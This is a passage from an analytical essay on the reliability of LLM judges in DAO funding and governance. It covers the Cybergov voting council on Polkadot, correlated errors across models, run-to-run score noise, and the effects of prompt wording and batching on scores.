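A larger test suggests that training a model on real ratings works better than describing people in a prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, turned samples of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking. They also compared it with a second summary.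 The researchers call the data set DeliberationBank.

LLM judges received the same material and guidelines as the human raters, including the opinion each person had written. In effect, a judge had to use one short statement by a person to predict how that person would rate a text, which is close to what a stakeholder-aligned agent does with a proposal. The correlation between the judges' ratings and people's actual ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities.

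The researchers also trained DeliberationJudge, a small language model that outputs scores instead of text, on 3,600 of the human evaluations and tested it on the other 900. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most LLM judges took more than eight seconds.

Some of that advantage may not carry over. The small model was trained and tested on the same ten questions, so it could learn what people tend to like in a summary on each topic, which the LLM judges had no chance to do. A single person's rating is also noisy, which limits how high any correlation can go. Rating a summary is a better-defined task than judging whether to fund a project. A DAO would need its own training data, with members scoring real proposals on the DAO's criteria. Jansen and Verdot's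 first stage, where members do all the scoring themselves, would produce this data, though collecting thousands of ratings might take years.

DeliberationBank also gives some idea of what happens when a model condenses a group's statements into a profile. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of its questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most Americans. DeliberationJudge scored how well models' summaries represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower on opinions the writers considered unusual, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall average score.

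When software selected opinions with unusual content instead, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, although the two methods picked out mostly different people. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. DeliberationJudge may underrate how well a summary fits opinions unlike those it trained on, so the true gaps could be smaller. Still, a profile learned from a forum archive will probably lose unusual views first, and a longer archive may not help much, because the summaries stopped improving after about 100 opinions.

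An alternative to group profiles is to give each person an agent they can correct. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, a debate system from Singapore in which an agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online deliberations. Users can read what their agent wrote and correct it at any time. This would catch many stereotypes, because people notice errors about themselves, while nobody in particular is responsible for checking a group profile such as "traders". But it requires attention from every user, and DAOs turned to agents largely because members had little attention to give.

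### Cybergov: three models with a real vote

Cybergov is one of the few systems of this kind whose votes have counted. It voted on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders decide on spending and other changes by referendum. The Web3 Foundation lent voting power to selected delegates through a programme called Decentralized Voices, and in 2025 a developer applied to join and let software decide his votes. Karim's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* proposed a council of three open-source language models that would read the same material under different instructions.

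The model called Balthazar would prioritise Polkadot's long-term growth and market position, Caspar the treasury and developer activity, and Melchior security and decentralisation. The system would vote yes or no only if at least two of the three agreed, and would otherwise abstain. The roles reflect priorities that Karim thought important rather than a survey of Polkadot's members, so it makes little sense to ask how faithfully they represent anyone.

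*Cybergov V0*, Karim's account of the first working version, describes a program that checks every hour for new referendums and saves the text of each proposal. A separate model with neutral instructions answers some simple questions about that text, and the three voting models read the cleaned-up result. The system then casts its vote on the blockchain and posts each model's reasons. Karim built the system in 10 to 15 hours.

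This version reads only text and abstains if a proposal depends heavily on outside links. Karim set this rule because a linked page can change after the vote, and nobody could then check what the decision was based on. A reader replied that the linked documents often hold the budget and the detailed milestones. The rule therefore makes votes easier to verify but excludes some of the most useful evidence. Applicants who expect a "no" can also easily get an abstention instead by relying heavily on links. Karim calls this version an "evaluator", which can judge whether a proposal looks good, and not a "discriminator", which could judge whether the project is likely to deliver.

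In one vote, a proposer had submitted a faulty referendum by mistake and asked everyone to disregard it. All three models abstained, according to Polkassembly, a site that archives Polkadot referendums. Melchior's explanation described its purpose as finding "sustainable ecosystem growth and value accrual for DOT" (DOT is Polkadot's token). This is quite different from the security role in the application. The published prompt would show whether Karim changed the role before launch or the model departed from its instructions. The human voters rejected the referendum by about 30.7 million DOT to 10, according to Subsquare's *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard*. One wrote that he had voted no because the proposer asked for it. Cybergov's abstention did no harm, but a person would have seen immediately what to do.

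Cybergov's group of delegates served from 1 September 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*. The news aggregator Blockchain News reported in December 2025 that the foundation planned to end the whole programme after that group. Karim had said he would consider the project a success if anyone besides the foundation delegated votes to it, which measures popularity rather than the quality of its decisions. One abstention on an empty referendum does not show how well the models judged real requests for money. The votes are public, so somebody could compare them with how the funded projects turned out, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

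SAXEMBERG, another applicant to the same programme, proposed a human check in *Decentralized Voices*. A group of members could hold a second vote to change a model's decision to an abstention, but not to its opposite.

### What the published hashes prove

Karim expected people to accuse him of secretly choosing the votes, so he made the process checkable. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same hash. Cybergov hashes everything that goes into and comes out of the models, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and hashes the manifest too. It records the manifest's hash on the blockchain with the vote. The program that queries the models runs on GitHub's servers, outside Karim's control, and prints the same hash in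 a public log.

Anyone can download the files, recalculate the hashes and compare them with those on the blockchain. If they match, nobody has altered the files since Cybergov recorded them when it voted. The log also numbers each run, so gaps in the sequence could reveal that Karim had rerun the models until he liked the answer. He concedes that he could feed the models a forged proposal, but argues that people would notice. They would notice only if somebody compared the saved text with the original.

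Matching hashes don't show that the judgement was sound. They would still match if the proposal's budget were invented, the instructions unfair or the models' reasoning absurd. While testing the system, Karim submitted a proposal to build a forest on the moon, and all three models rejected it. The proof would have been equally good if they had approved it. The hashes also can't show which model wrote an answer. Karim's application says he would reach the models through an outside service, OpenRouter, and a hash of the answer can verify only the text that such a service sends back.

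### Does a majority of three help?

Karim's case for using three models is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each model is right more often than not and they judge independently, he argues, combining their votes makes the right result significantly more likely. If each judge is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

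With $p = 0.6$ this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time. Karim assumes only that each model beats a coin toss. At 51%, the majority is right 51.5% of the time, a gain that hardly justifies paying for two more models. At 40%, it is right only 35.2% of the time, because voting also amplifies the errors of judges who are usually wrong. Larger panels gain more, and the majority of fifteen independent judges at 60% would be right about 79% of the time.

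If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the accuracy of their majority vote stays at 60%. If they give the same judgement on half the proposals and judge the rest independently, it rises to 62.4%.

The panel's majority vote can also be right less than 60% of the time. Suppose each of three judges gets four out of ten proposals wrong. If exactly two judges are wrong on each of six proposals, the majority is right only 40% of the time. If all three are wrong on one proposal and their other nine mistakes fall on nine different proposals, the majority is right 90% of the time. The judges' individual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the panel's accuracy unless someone has measured how their mistakes overlap.

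### How often different models err together

Several groups have measured this overlap, mostly with multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

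Random picking is too low a baseline for how often models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by estimating, for each question, how often other models that get it wrong choose the same answer. The correction matters for working out why two models resemble each other, but it matters less to a DAO, because a majority vote can't correct a shared mistake, whatever caused it.

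Models from the same company erred together more often on both leaderboards. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Karim plans to replace his models with better ones as they appear. That should make each vote more accurate, but probably also less independent of the other two.

In their test closest to scoring proposals, twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. The models' errors, measured as differences from the human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 with one another. This probably overstates how much the models have in common. If the human rating for a résumé is oddly low, every model appears to err upwards on it, which creates correlation even between otherwise unrelated models.

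The résumé data also suggest a problem for people who apply to many organisations. In a simulation, each of 20 employers picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if every employer had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable for the job. But if one DAO's model wrongly rejects a developer, the next DAO's model may well do the same, even if it is a different model.

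*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority may still have been more accurate than a typical model in the panel, so voting could help an organisation that can't tell in advance which model is best. But a DAO that can test models on proposals with known outcomes might do better to use the best one than to let weaker models outvote it.

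Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared mistakes either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that all four models tested were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident. The sample is tiny, and the models' wrong answers didn't match significantly more often than expected by chance, so this is at most a hint that agreement between models from different companies can mislead.

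In a yes/no vote, two judges who are both wrong necessarily give the same answer, so it is useful to measure how often they are wrong about the same proposals. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer, a measure that also works for yes/no votes. Two independent judges who are each wrong 40% of the time would score 25%, and two identical ones would score 100%. A DAO could calculate this for its own panel from past proposals if it had an agreed record of which decisions were mistakes.

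Cybergov's three voting models can also share errors because they all read text that one other model has already processed. If that model drops a digit from the budget, all three judge the wrong amount, however different they are. Their judgements would be more independent if each model read the original proposal.

### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

The jury theorem assumes that all the judges are answering the same question and that it has a right answer. For the fraud-warning tool, that question might be whether the two developers can finish it for $50,000. If the judges' mistakes are reasonably independent, a majority will be wrong less often than a single judge.

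Funding the tool might benefit traders but hurt honest issuers of small tokens. Suppose agents for traders and token holders vote yes and the issuers' agent votes no. All three may be right about what their group wants, in which case the two-to-one vote gives two groups their way over the third without correcting any mistake. Cybergov uses three models with different priorities, which may disagree because one has misread the proposal or because growth and security conflict. Its two-of-three rule treats both cases the same way.

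Unfaithful agents are also most likely to change the outcome when groups disagree. Suppose three agents decide by majority, and each votes as its group would 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all three groups support a proposal, the agents approve it 89.6% of the time. If two groups support it and one opposes it, the agents approve it only 70.4% of the time, because one error by either supporting group's agent usually reverses the result.

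A DAO could find out which kind of disagreement it has by giving every agent the same verified answer to the disputed factual question and having them score again. If the scores converge, the disagreement was mostly about facts. If the issuers' agent still scores the tool at 15 when its prompt states that the tool wrongly flags one honest token in fifty, its objection is about who is harmed by those errors. Running more models won't settle that objection, and members need to see that score separately from the average. The DAO could also swap two groups' profiles and check whether the scores move with them. If the scores hardly change, they mostly reflect the underlying model's own preferences.

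## Whether the same proposal gets the same score twice

If a DAO swaps two agents' profiles and a proposal's score falls from 70 to 64, the swap could have caused the drop, or the score could vary that much between identical runs. To find out, the DAO has to score the same proposal again without changing anything.

### Why identical inputs give different scores

Most of the variation in scores comes from sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling by making the model always choose the most likely next token, but identical inputs often still get different scores.

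The remaining differences come from rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A model computes each probability from a very large number of such sums, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the provider is processing at that moment. The effect on a probability is tiny, but if two pieces of text are almost tied for likeliest, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

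*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in German public administration, used GPT-4o mini as a judge, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random draw. The judge scored 200 answers per task ten times each, and the scores for a single answer still had a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. OpenAI doesn't promise identical output under these settings.

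A newer model's scores varied less often, but sometimes by a lot. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged how accurately 312 pieces of web code reproduced pictures of tables. It scored each one from 0 to 100 three times at temperature zero. All three scores matched in 68.6% of cases. The gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 2.6 points across all cases and about 8 points where the scores differed, and the largest gap was 25. The provider had routed requests through two different serving systems, which Kim names as a possible but unconfirmed cause of the variation.

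Gemini-3-Flash, by contrast, repeated its scores exactly in the travel-plan experiment described earlier. An organisation therefore can't tell much about whether scores will repeat from the temperature setting or the model's brand name, and has to test its own set-up.

Even perfect repetition at temperature zero would hide the model's uncertainty without reducing it. Suppose a model gives 51% probability to a score of 62 and 49% to a score of 58. At temperature zero it always answers 62, and the applicant never learns that 58 was almost as likely.

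### Three judges, three runs

The most direct test of run-to-run consistency is the October 2025 work by Haldar and Hockenmaier, the source of the first section's prompt and measures of agreement. They ran three openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, three times each at temperature 0.6. One task was to decide whether each of 5,212 summaries was factually consistent with its source article. Another was to compare 761 pairs of chatbot conversations and choose the better one in each pair or call a tie.

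The table shows each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. The last three columns show how accurately each judge matched human labels on the summaries. Accuracy is calculated separately for consistent and inconsistent summaries and then averaged, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
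|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge answered yes to half of all items, two runs would contradict each other on about 34% of items at Llama's alpha of 0.33, and on about 11% at Qwen3's 0.79. On the conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

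Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy. Their evidence is thin, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs of the same judge. It is safer to conclude that one run without sampling is about as accurate as one run with it. An organisation that turns sampling off still misses the 1.2 to 2.5 points that taking the majority of three runs adds.

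Changing the prompt didn't help. The researchers added ten worked examples, asked the models to think step by step, and tried both together, but no alpha on the summaries changed by more than 0.015. They tested no proprietary models. They also couldn't compare the models with people on this measure, because the human raters hadn't been asked to score the same item twice. A DAO that replaces an inconsistent model with a human committee may therefore not gain any consistency.

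### Whether concrete criteria help

Other researchers found much steadier judges. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to score records of AI agents' work on several criteria. Most of them work at Snowflake, a data company that builds such agents. Over five runs on 59 records of research tasks, alpha was 0.93 for efficiency (whether the agent took redundant steps), 0.91 for the choice of tools, 0.73 for logical consistency and 0.63 for the quality of the agent's plan.

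This looks like good evidence that models score concrete criteria more consistently than vague ones. A redundant step is visible in the record, whereas a plan can be good in many ways. Jia and colleagues then used a program to rewrite the plan-quality instructions repeatedly, keeping versions that reduced the spread between runs. The successful versions had finer scoring rubrics and more explicit boundaries between scores. Alpha rose from 0.63 to 0.81, and the average standard deviation fell from 17 points to 8 on a 100-point scale. Minimising spread could have produced a judge that gives everything the same score, but that alone wouldn't have raised alpha.

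On 31 records of programming tasks, the order reversed, with alpha falling to 0.62 for efficiency and rising to 0.96 for logical consistency. Part of this reversal is an artefact of alpha, which tends to be lower when the items are alike. Efficiency scores varied slightly less between runs than before, as their average standard deviation fell from 5.3 to 4.1 points. Logical consistency scores did become more stable, with their standard deviation falling from 7.9 to 3.8 points.

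The summary-rating task from Haldar and Hockenmaier also fits the theory poorly. All three judges had low consistency on fluency, which the instructions defined in fairly concrete terms such as grammar, spelling and punctuation. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were much more consistent on coherence, which sounds vaguer. But if most of the summaries were about equally fluent, alpha would be low here too, even if the scores changed little between runs.

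Defining criteria precisely still seems worthwhile, because the rewritten plan-quality rubric helped a good deal when tested on the same criterion. For the fraud-warning tool, "the budget gives a cost for each milestone" should produce steadier answers than "the budget is reasonable". The danger is that the first criterion is easier to score because it requires less. A DAO should check the standard deviation for each criterion as well as alpha, or it may rewrite a criterion that was never noisy.

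### What averaging several runs achieves

Suppose an organisation scores many proposals several times each. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of the proposals' true averages, meaning the scores each would get over endless runs, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be the variance between runs of the same proposal. The reliability of a single run is the share of the total variance that reflects differences between proposals:

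$$r = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Averaging $k$ independent runs leaves the differences between proposals alone and divides the noise variance by $k$. Putting $\sigma_e^2/k$ in place of $\sigma_e^2$ and rearranging gives the reliability of the average:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, report both quantities. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 20 plans for a space-mining competition five times each, marking 26 criteria true or false and adding up the points. The reliability of one run was 0.748. The formula gives

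$$r_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.748}{1 + 4 \times 0.748} = \frac{3.74}{3.992} = 0.937$$

which is exactly the published figure for the average of five. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't an independent test. The statistic they used, the intraclass correlation, computes the five-run value from the same variances as the single-run value, so the two must obey the formula. A real test would score the plans another five times and compare the two sets of averages. With only 20 plans, the single-run figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87. At the lower end, five runs would reach 0.88.

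The first few extra runs bring most of the benefit. If a single run has a reliability of 0.748, averaging two runs gives 0.86, three give 0.90 and ten give 0.97. A less reliable model needs more runs. If alpha is used as $r$, Llama 3.1 would need nine runs on the summaries to reach 0.8, and Qwen3 would need two.

A judge with high reliability can still be too noisy for a particular decision, because $r$ depends on how much the proposals differ as well as on the noise in the scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and the proposals' true averages have a standard deviation of 15, $r$ is 0.9. If the true averages have a standard deviation of only 5, the same judge has an $r$ of 0.5. A DAO that tests its judge on a mixture of excellent proposals and spam will therefore get a higher $r$ than the judge would have on the middling proposals it is then used to score.

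del Campo and colleagues went on to use single runs for their main comparison of AI models. That was sensible, because they averaged scores over about 100 plans per model and much of the noise cancelled out. Two developers with one request get no such cancellation.

### Decisions near a cut-off

Suppose the developers' request would average 62 over endless runs, the cut-off is 60, and scores vary around 62 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The cut-off is 0.4 standard deviations below the average, so a single run rejects the request about 34% of the time. The mean of five runs has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, which puts the cut-off 0.89 standard deviations away and reduces the chance of rejection to about 19%. In general, with true average $m$, cut-off $c$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and $k$ runs,

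$$P(\text{reject}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(c-m)\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The table applies this to other averages.

| True average | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 42% | 36% | 33% | 26% |
| 62 | 34% | 24% | 19% | 10% |
| 65 | 16% | 4% | 1% | under 1% |
| 70 | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

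A standard deviation of 5 is realistic for some judges, since GPT-4o mini came close to it at temperature zero. It can also result from noisier scores on separate criteria. In the earlier example with weights of 50, 30 and 20, if every criterion score had a standard deviation of 8 and the errors were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 4.9. Funding won that example by 64 to 58, and this much noise in both totals would reverse the result in roughly one run in five. If the model writes all its scores in one answer, an early remark may influence several of them, so the errors may not be independent and the total could be noisier.

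Noise also helps weak proposals. A request with a true average of 58 passes a single run 34% of the time. If the developers can resubmit the same text for a new score, their chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 72%. The DAO can prevent this by averaging any new scores for unchanged text with the old ones.

If a DAO funds the highest-ranked requests until the money runs out, the score a request needs depends on how the others score. With the same noise, a request averaging 62 outranks one averaging 64 in 39% of comparisons when each is scored once, and in 26% when each score is averaged over five runs. Kim's test compared eight versions of each table, and the same version or versions came top in all three scorings for only 16 of 39 tables. The eight versions were often identical or nearly so, so real proposals should be easier to rank.

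Averaging the scores is usually better than counting how many runs pass. For the request at 62, a majority vote of five runs rejects it 23% of the time, compared with 19% for the mean, because a 59 and a 40 count the same in a vote. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, but Kim's scores mostly stayed the same and occasionally jumped. If five runs return 62, 62, 62, 62 and 45, the mean is 58.6 and the request fails, while the median is still 62. An organisation should look at its own repeated scores before choosing a method.

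### What to report with a score

If a report gives only a score of 62, members can't know whether another run would have reversed the decision. They could judge this if the report also gave the number of runs, the standard deviation between them, and the share of runs on the other side of the cut-off. Suppose five runs of the developers' request return 68, 55, 64, 61 and 62. The report would give a mean of 62 from five runs, a standard deviation of 4.7, and one run in five below the cut-off, which would have meant rejection.

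The share of contrary runs is the easiest figure to understand, but it is unreliable when there are few runs. A request with a 34% chance of rejection in each run still passes all five runs 12% of the time. When all five runs agree, the true rate of contrary runs could plausibly be as high as 45%, so the report needs the standard deviation too. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that as well, so the DAO should first measure it over many past proposals and use that figure when it sets its rules.

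Once the DAO knows the spread, it can work out which results are too close to the cut-off to be reliable. Noise has at most a 5% chance of putting a proposal on the wrong side if the proposal's true average is at least $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ from the cut-off. With a standard deviation of 5 and five runs, that is 3.7 points. The DAO could treat averages between about 56 and 64 as undecided and send those proposals to members.

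It could instead run the model more times. Meeting the 5% standard takes 3 runs for a request 5 points from the cut-off, 17 at 2 points and 68 at 1 point. Cost may not be an obstacle, since Kim reports paying about $13 for 3,812 calls to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, though a long proposal or a larger model would cost more. But it makes little sense to use 68 runs to establish that a request deserves 61 rather than 59 when nobody chose the cut-off of 60 that precisely.

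The DAO also has to decide how many times to run the model before it starts, and publish every result. Otherwise an operator can keep running the model and stop when they like the average. A numbered public log like Cybergov's would help members detect whether an operator has done this.

### A steady score can still be wrong

All of this deals with random error. If a judge's scores are too high by $b$ points on average for a given proposal, and vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the mean of $k$ runs is

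$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. With $b = 20$ and $\sigma = 5$, going from one run to five reduces the typical error from 20.6 points to 20.1. Switching judge models may change $b$ considerably. Dalerci and colleagues found that scores differed two to four times as much between models as between runs of one model.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately in September 2026. Two models small enough to run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the models' scores.

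| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Both judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, were very consistent but agreed poorly with human raters. LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent of the two, and its scores were further from the human ones. On the mathematics questions, its correlation with the human scores was 0.03, so its scores there contained almost no information about what people thought of the answers. The two models also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than either did with the human raters.

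These figures probably understate how well LLM judges can do. The judges were small, dated models, and the answers came from GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model an applicant would use today. The nine people evidently saw clear differences between the answers, because their scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. The low correlation therefore means more than it would if nearly all the answers had been equally bad. But an average of 0.97 is surprisingly high for ratings of open-ended text, and Tiwari's result needs repeating with current models and real proposals.

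The reporting rule would not reveal the errors of a judge like LLaMA-3-8B to a DAO using it. A proposal that people rate at 45 might score 68 in every run, with no spread and no contrary runs. If the DAO discovered that its judge scored proposals 23 points too high on average, it could subtract 23 from every score. But the correlation with human ratings would still be 0.275, so the judge would still put many of the wrong proposals above the cut-off.

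## How prompt wording and choice of model change the score

Repeating a run varies only the random sampling. The instructions, the order of the material, the scale and the model can also change the score, but they stay the same between runs. The DAO controls all of them, though many of these choices look too minor to discuss.

### Moving every score or changing the order

Suppose three funding requests score 66, 62 and 57, and the cut-off is 60. A slightly stricter prompt might take 5 points off each, giving 61, 57 and 52. The ranking is the same, but the second request now fails. Another wording might give 61, 65 and 57. The first two requests still pass, but their order is reversed, so a DAO with money for only one would fund a different team.

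A shift that raises or lowers every score by the same amount can change which requests pass a fixed cut-off, but it makes no difference to a DAO that ranks its requests and funds them from the top. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes absolute reliability, which counts such shifts as errors, from relative reliability, which does not.

Some distortions change scores unevenly but keep their order. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated judges that were too harsh, too generous or reluctant to use either end of the scale. With several criteria, even these distortions can change the overall ranking. Suppose two criteria count equally, and one request scores 90 and 30 while another scores 55 and 60. The first wins with an average of 60 to 57.5. If the judge avoids high scores on the first criterion and gives 75 instead of 90, that request's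 average drops to 52.5 and it loses.

### Rewording the instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 LLM judges on 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in wording. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study also repeated identical instructions, so that each judge's disagreement with itself could be subtracted from its disagreement between wordings. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero.

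| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two chatbot answers | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over judges whose repeated ratings matched on at least 90% of items. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical, but 79.2% when the wording changed. A DAO that had only repeated the same instruction would have concluded that Haiku's ratings were almost perfectly stable.

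The effects on the two tasks with A or B answers are less certain than they appear in the table. Once Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for the similarity between models from the same company, they could not establish that rewording caused a loss of more than 2 points on either task. They also tested no OpenAI models. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for exactly the same judgement, so some of the instability could be a sensible response to a slight difference in meaning.

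*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judges ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. For several questions, the majority verdict changed with the prompt.

Judges can also keep the same verdict when a change of wording reverses the meaning of a criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criteria, so that an answer that met the original criterion should fail the new one. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. Its verdicts may have reflected a general impression of each answer. A DAO can run the same check on its own judge by asking both whether a budget is reasonable and whether it is unreasonable.

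### The layout of criteria and scores

A typical prompt lists the possible scores, often with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that models favour scores in particular positions on that list, so listing them from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 can change the result. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also shifted the scores. The preferred positions varied by model, and using a few random orders was enough to reduce the error for most models.

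*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging all the yes/no criteria in one prompt with judging each in a separate prompt. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, answered yes more often when all the criteria were in one prompt, and the increase was much larger for criteria near the start and middle of the list than for those near the end. The answers of the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. With a small judge, a DAO that lists security first might therefore approve more insecure tools than one that lists it last. Separate prompts avoid this problem but require more calls.

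The rating scale also affects the score. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. But each step on that scale is worth 20 points out of 100, so a small change in wording can change the total a lot. A cut-off of 65 falls between 3 and 4, and many proposals will tie. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged their 1-to-5 ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the original loss therefore came from having more neighbouring answers to move between. A DAO could keep the coarse scale and average several ratings to restore some of the detail.

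### Several proposals in one prompt

When a model judges many applications in one prompt, which can save money, it may be less likely to accept a proposal just after accepting another. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three models accepted or rejected 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same tendency, and for Haiku it extended over the three previous decisions.

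The judges were also stricter in some batches than in others, although every batch contained the same proposals. Li and Ding model this as a random amount added to the log-odds of acceptance, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of every proposal in a batch. For GPT-5.4-mini, that amount had a variance of 1.17. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter and about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient. Because the shift is the same for the whole batch, it mostly affects decisions based on a fixed cut-off. Under their model, averaging over random orders recovers the best proposal if it is far enough ahead of the rest.

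In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested batches of 25 items that were not governance proposals. On harmful comments and short school answers, moving items to new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions by five small models and 6–15% of those by four larger ones. Rewording the instruction changed considerably fewer decisions. One correct school answer earned full marks when scored alone but only "partial" in two of three batches, and the model gave each verdict a probability of at least 85%.

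An accuracy test would have missed this because some decisions moved up and others down, so overall agreement with human labels hardly changed. On an easier task, judging star ratings from reviews, new batches changed only 3–4% of decisions. Scoring funding requests is probably more like the ambiguous tasks.

Shuffling the batches doesn't give the same results as having the model read each item alone. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random batches differed from the single-item verdict in 8–18% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt and having the software reuse its processing of the shared instructions to save money.

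The direction of the effect also depends on the model. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (May 2025) found that GPT-4o gave passages similar scores in a batch and on their own. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave far lower scores in a batch, except to passages at the front, so an organisation can't correct for the effect with one general rule.

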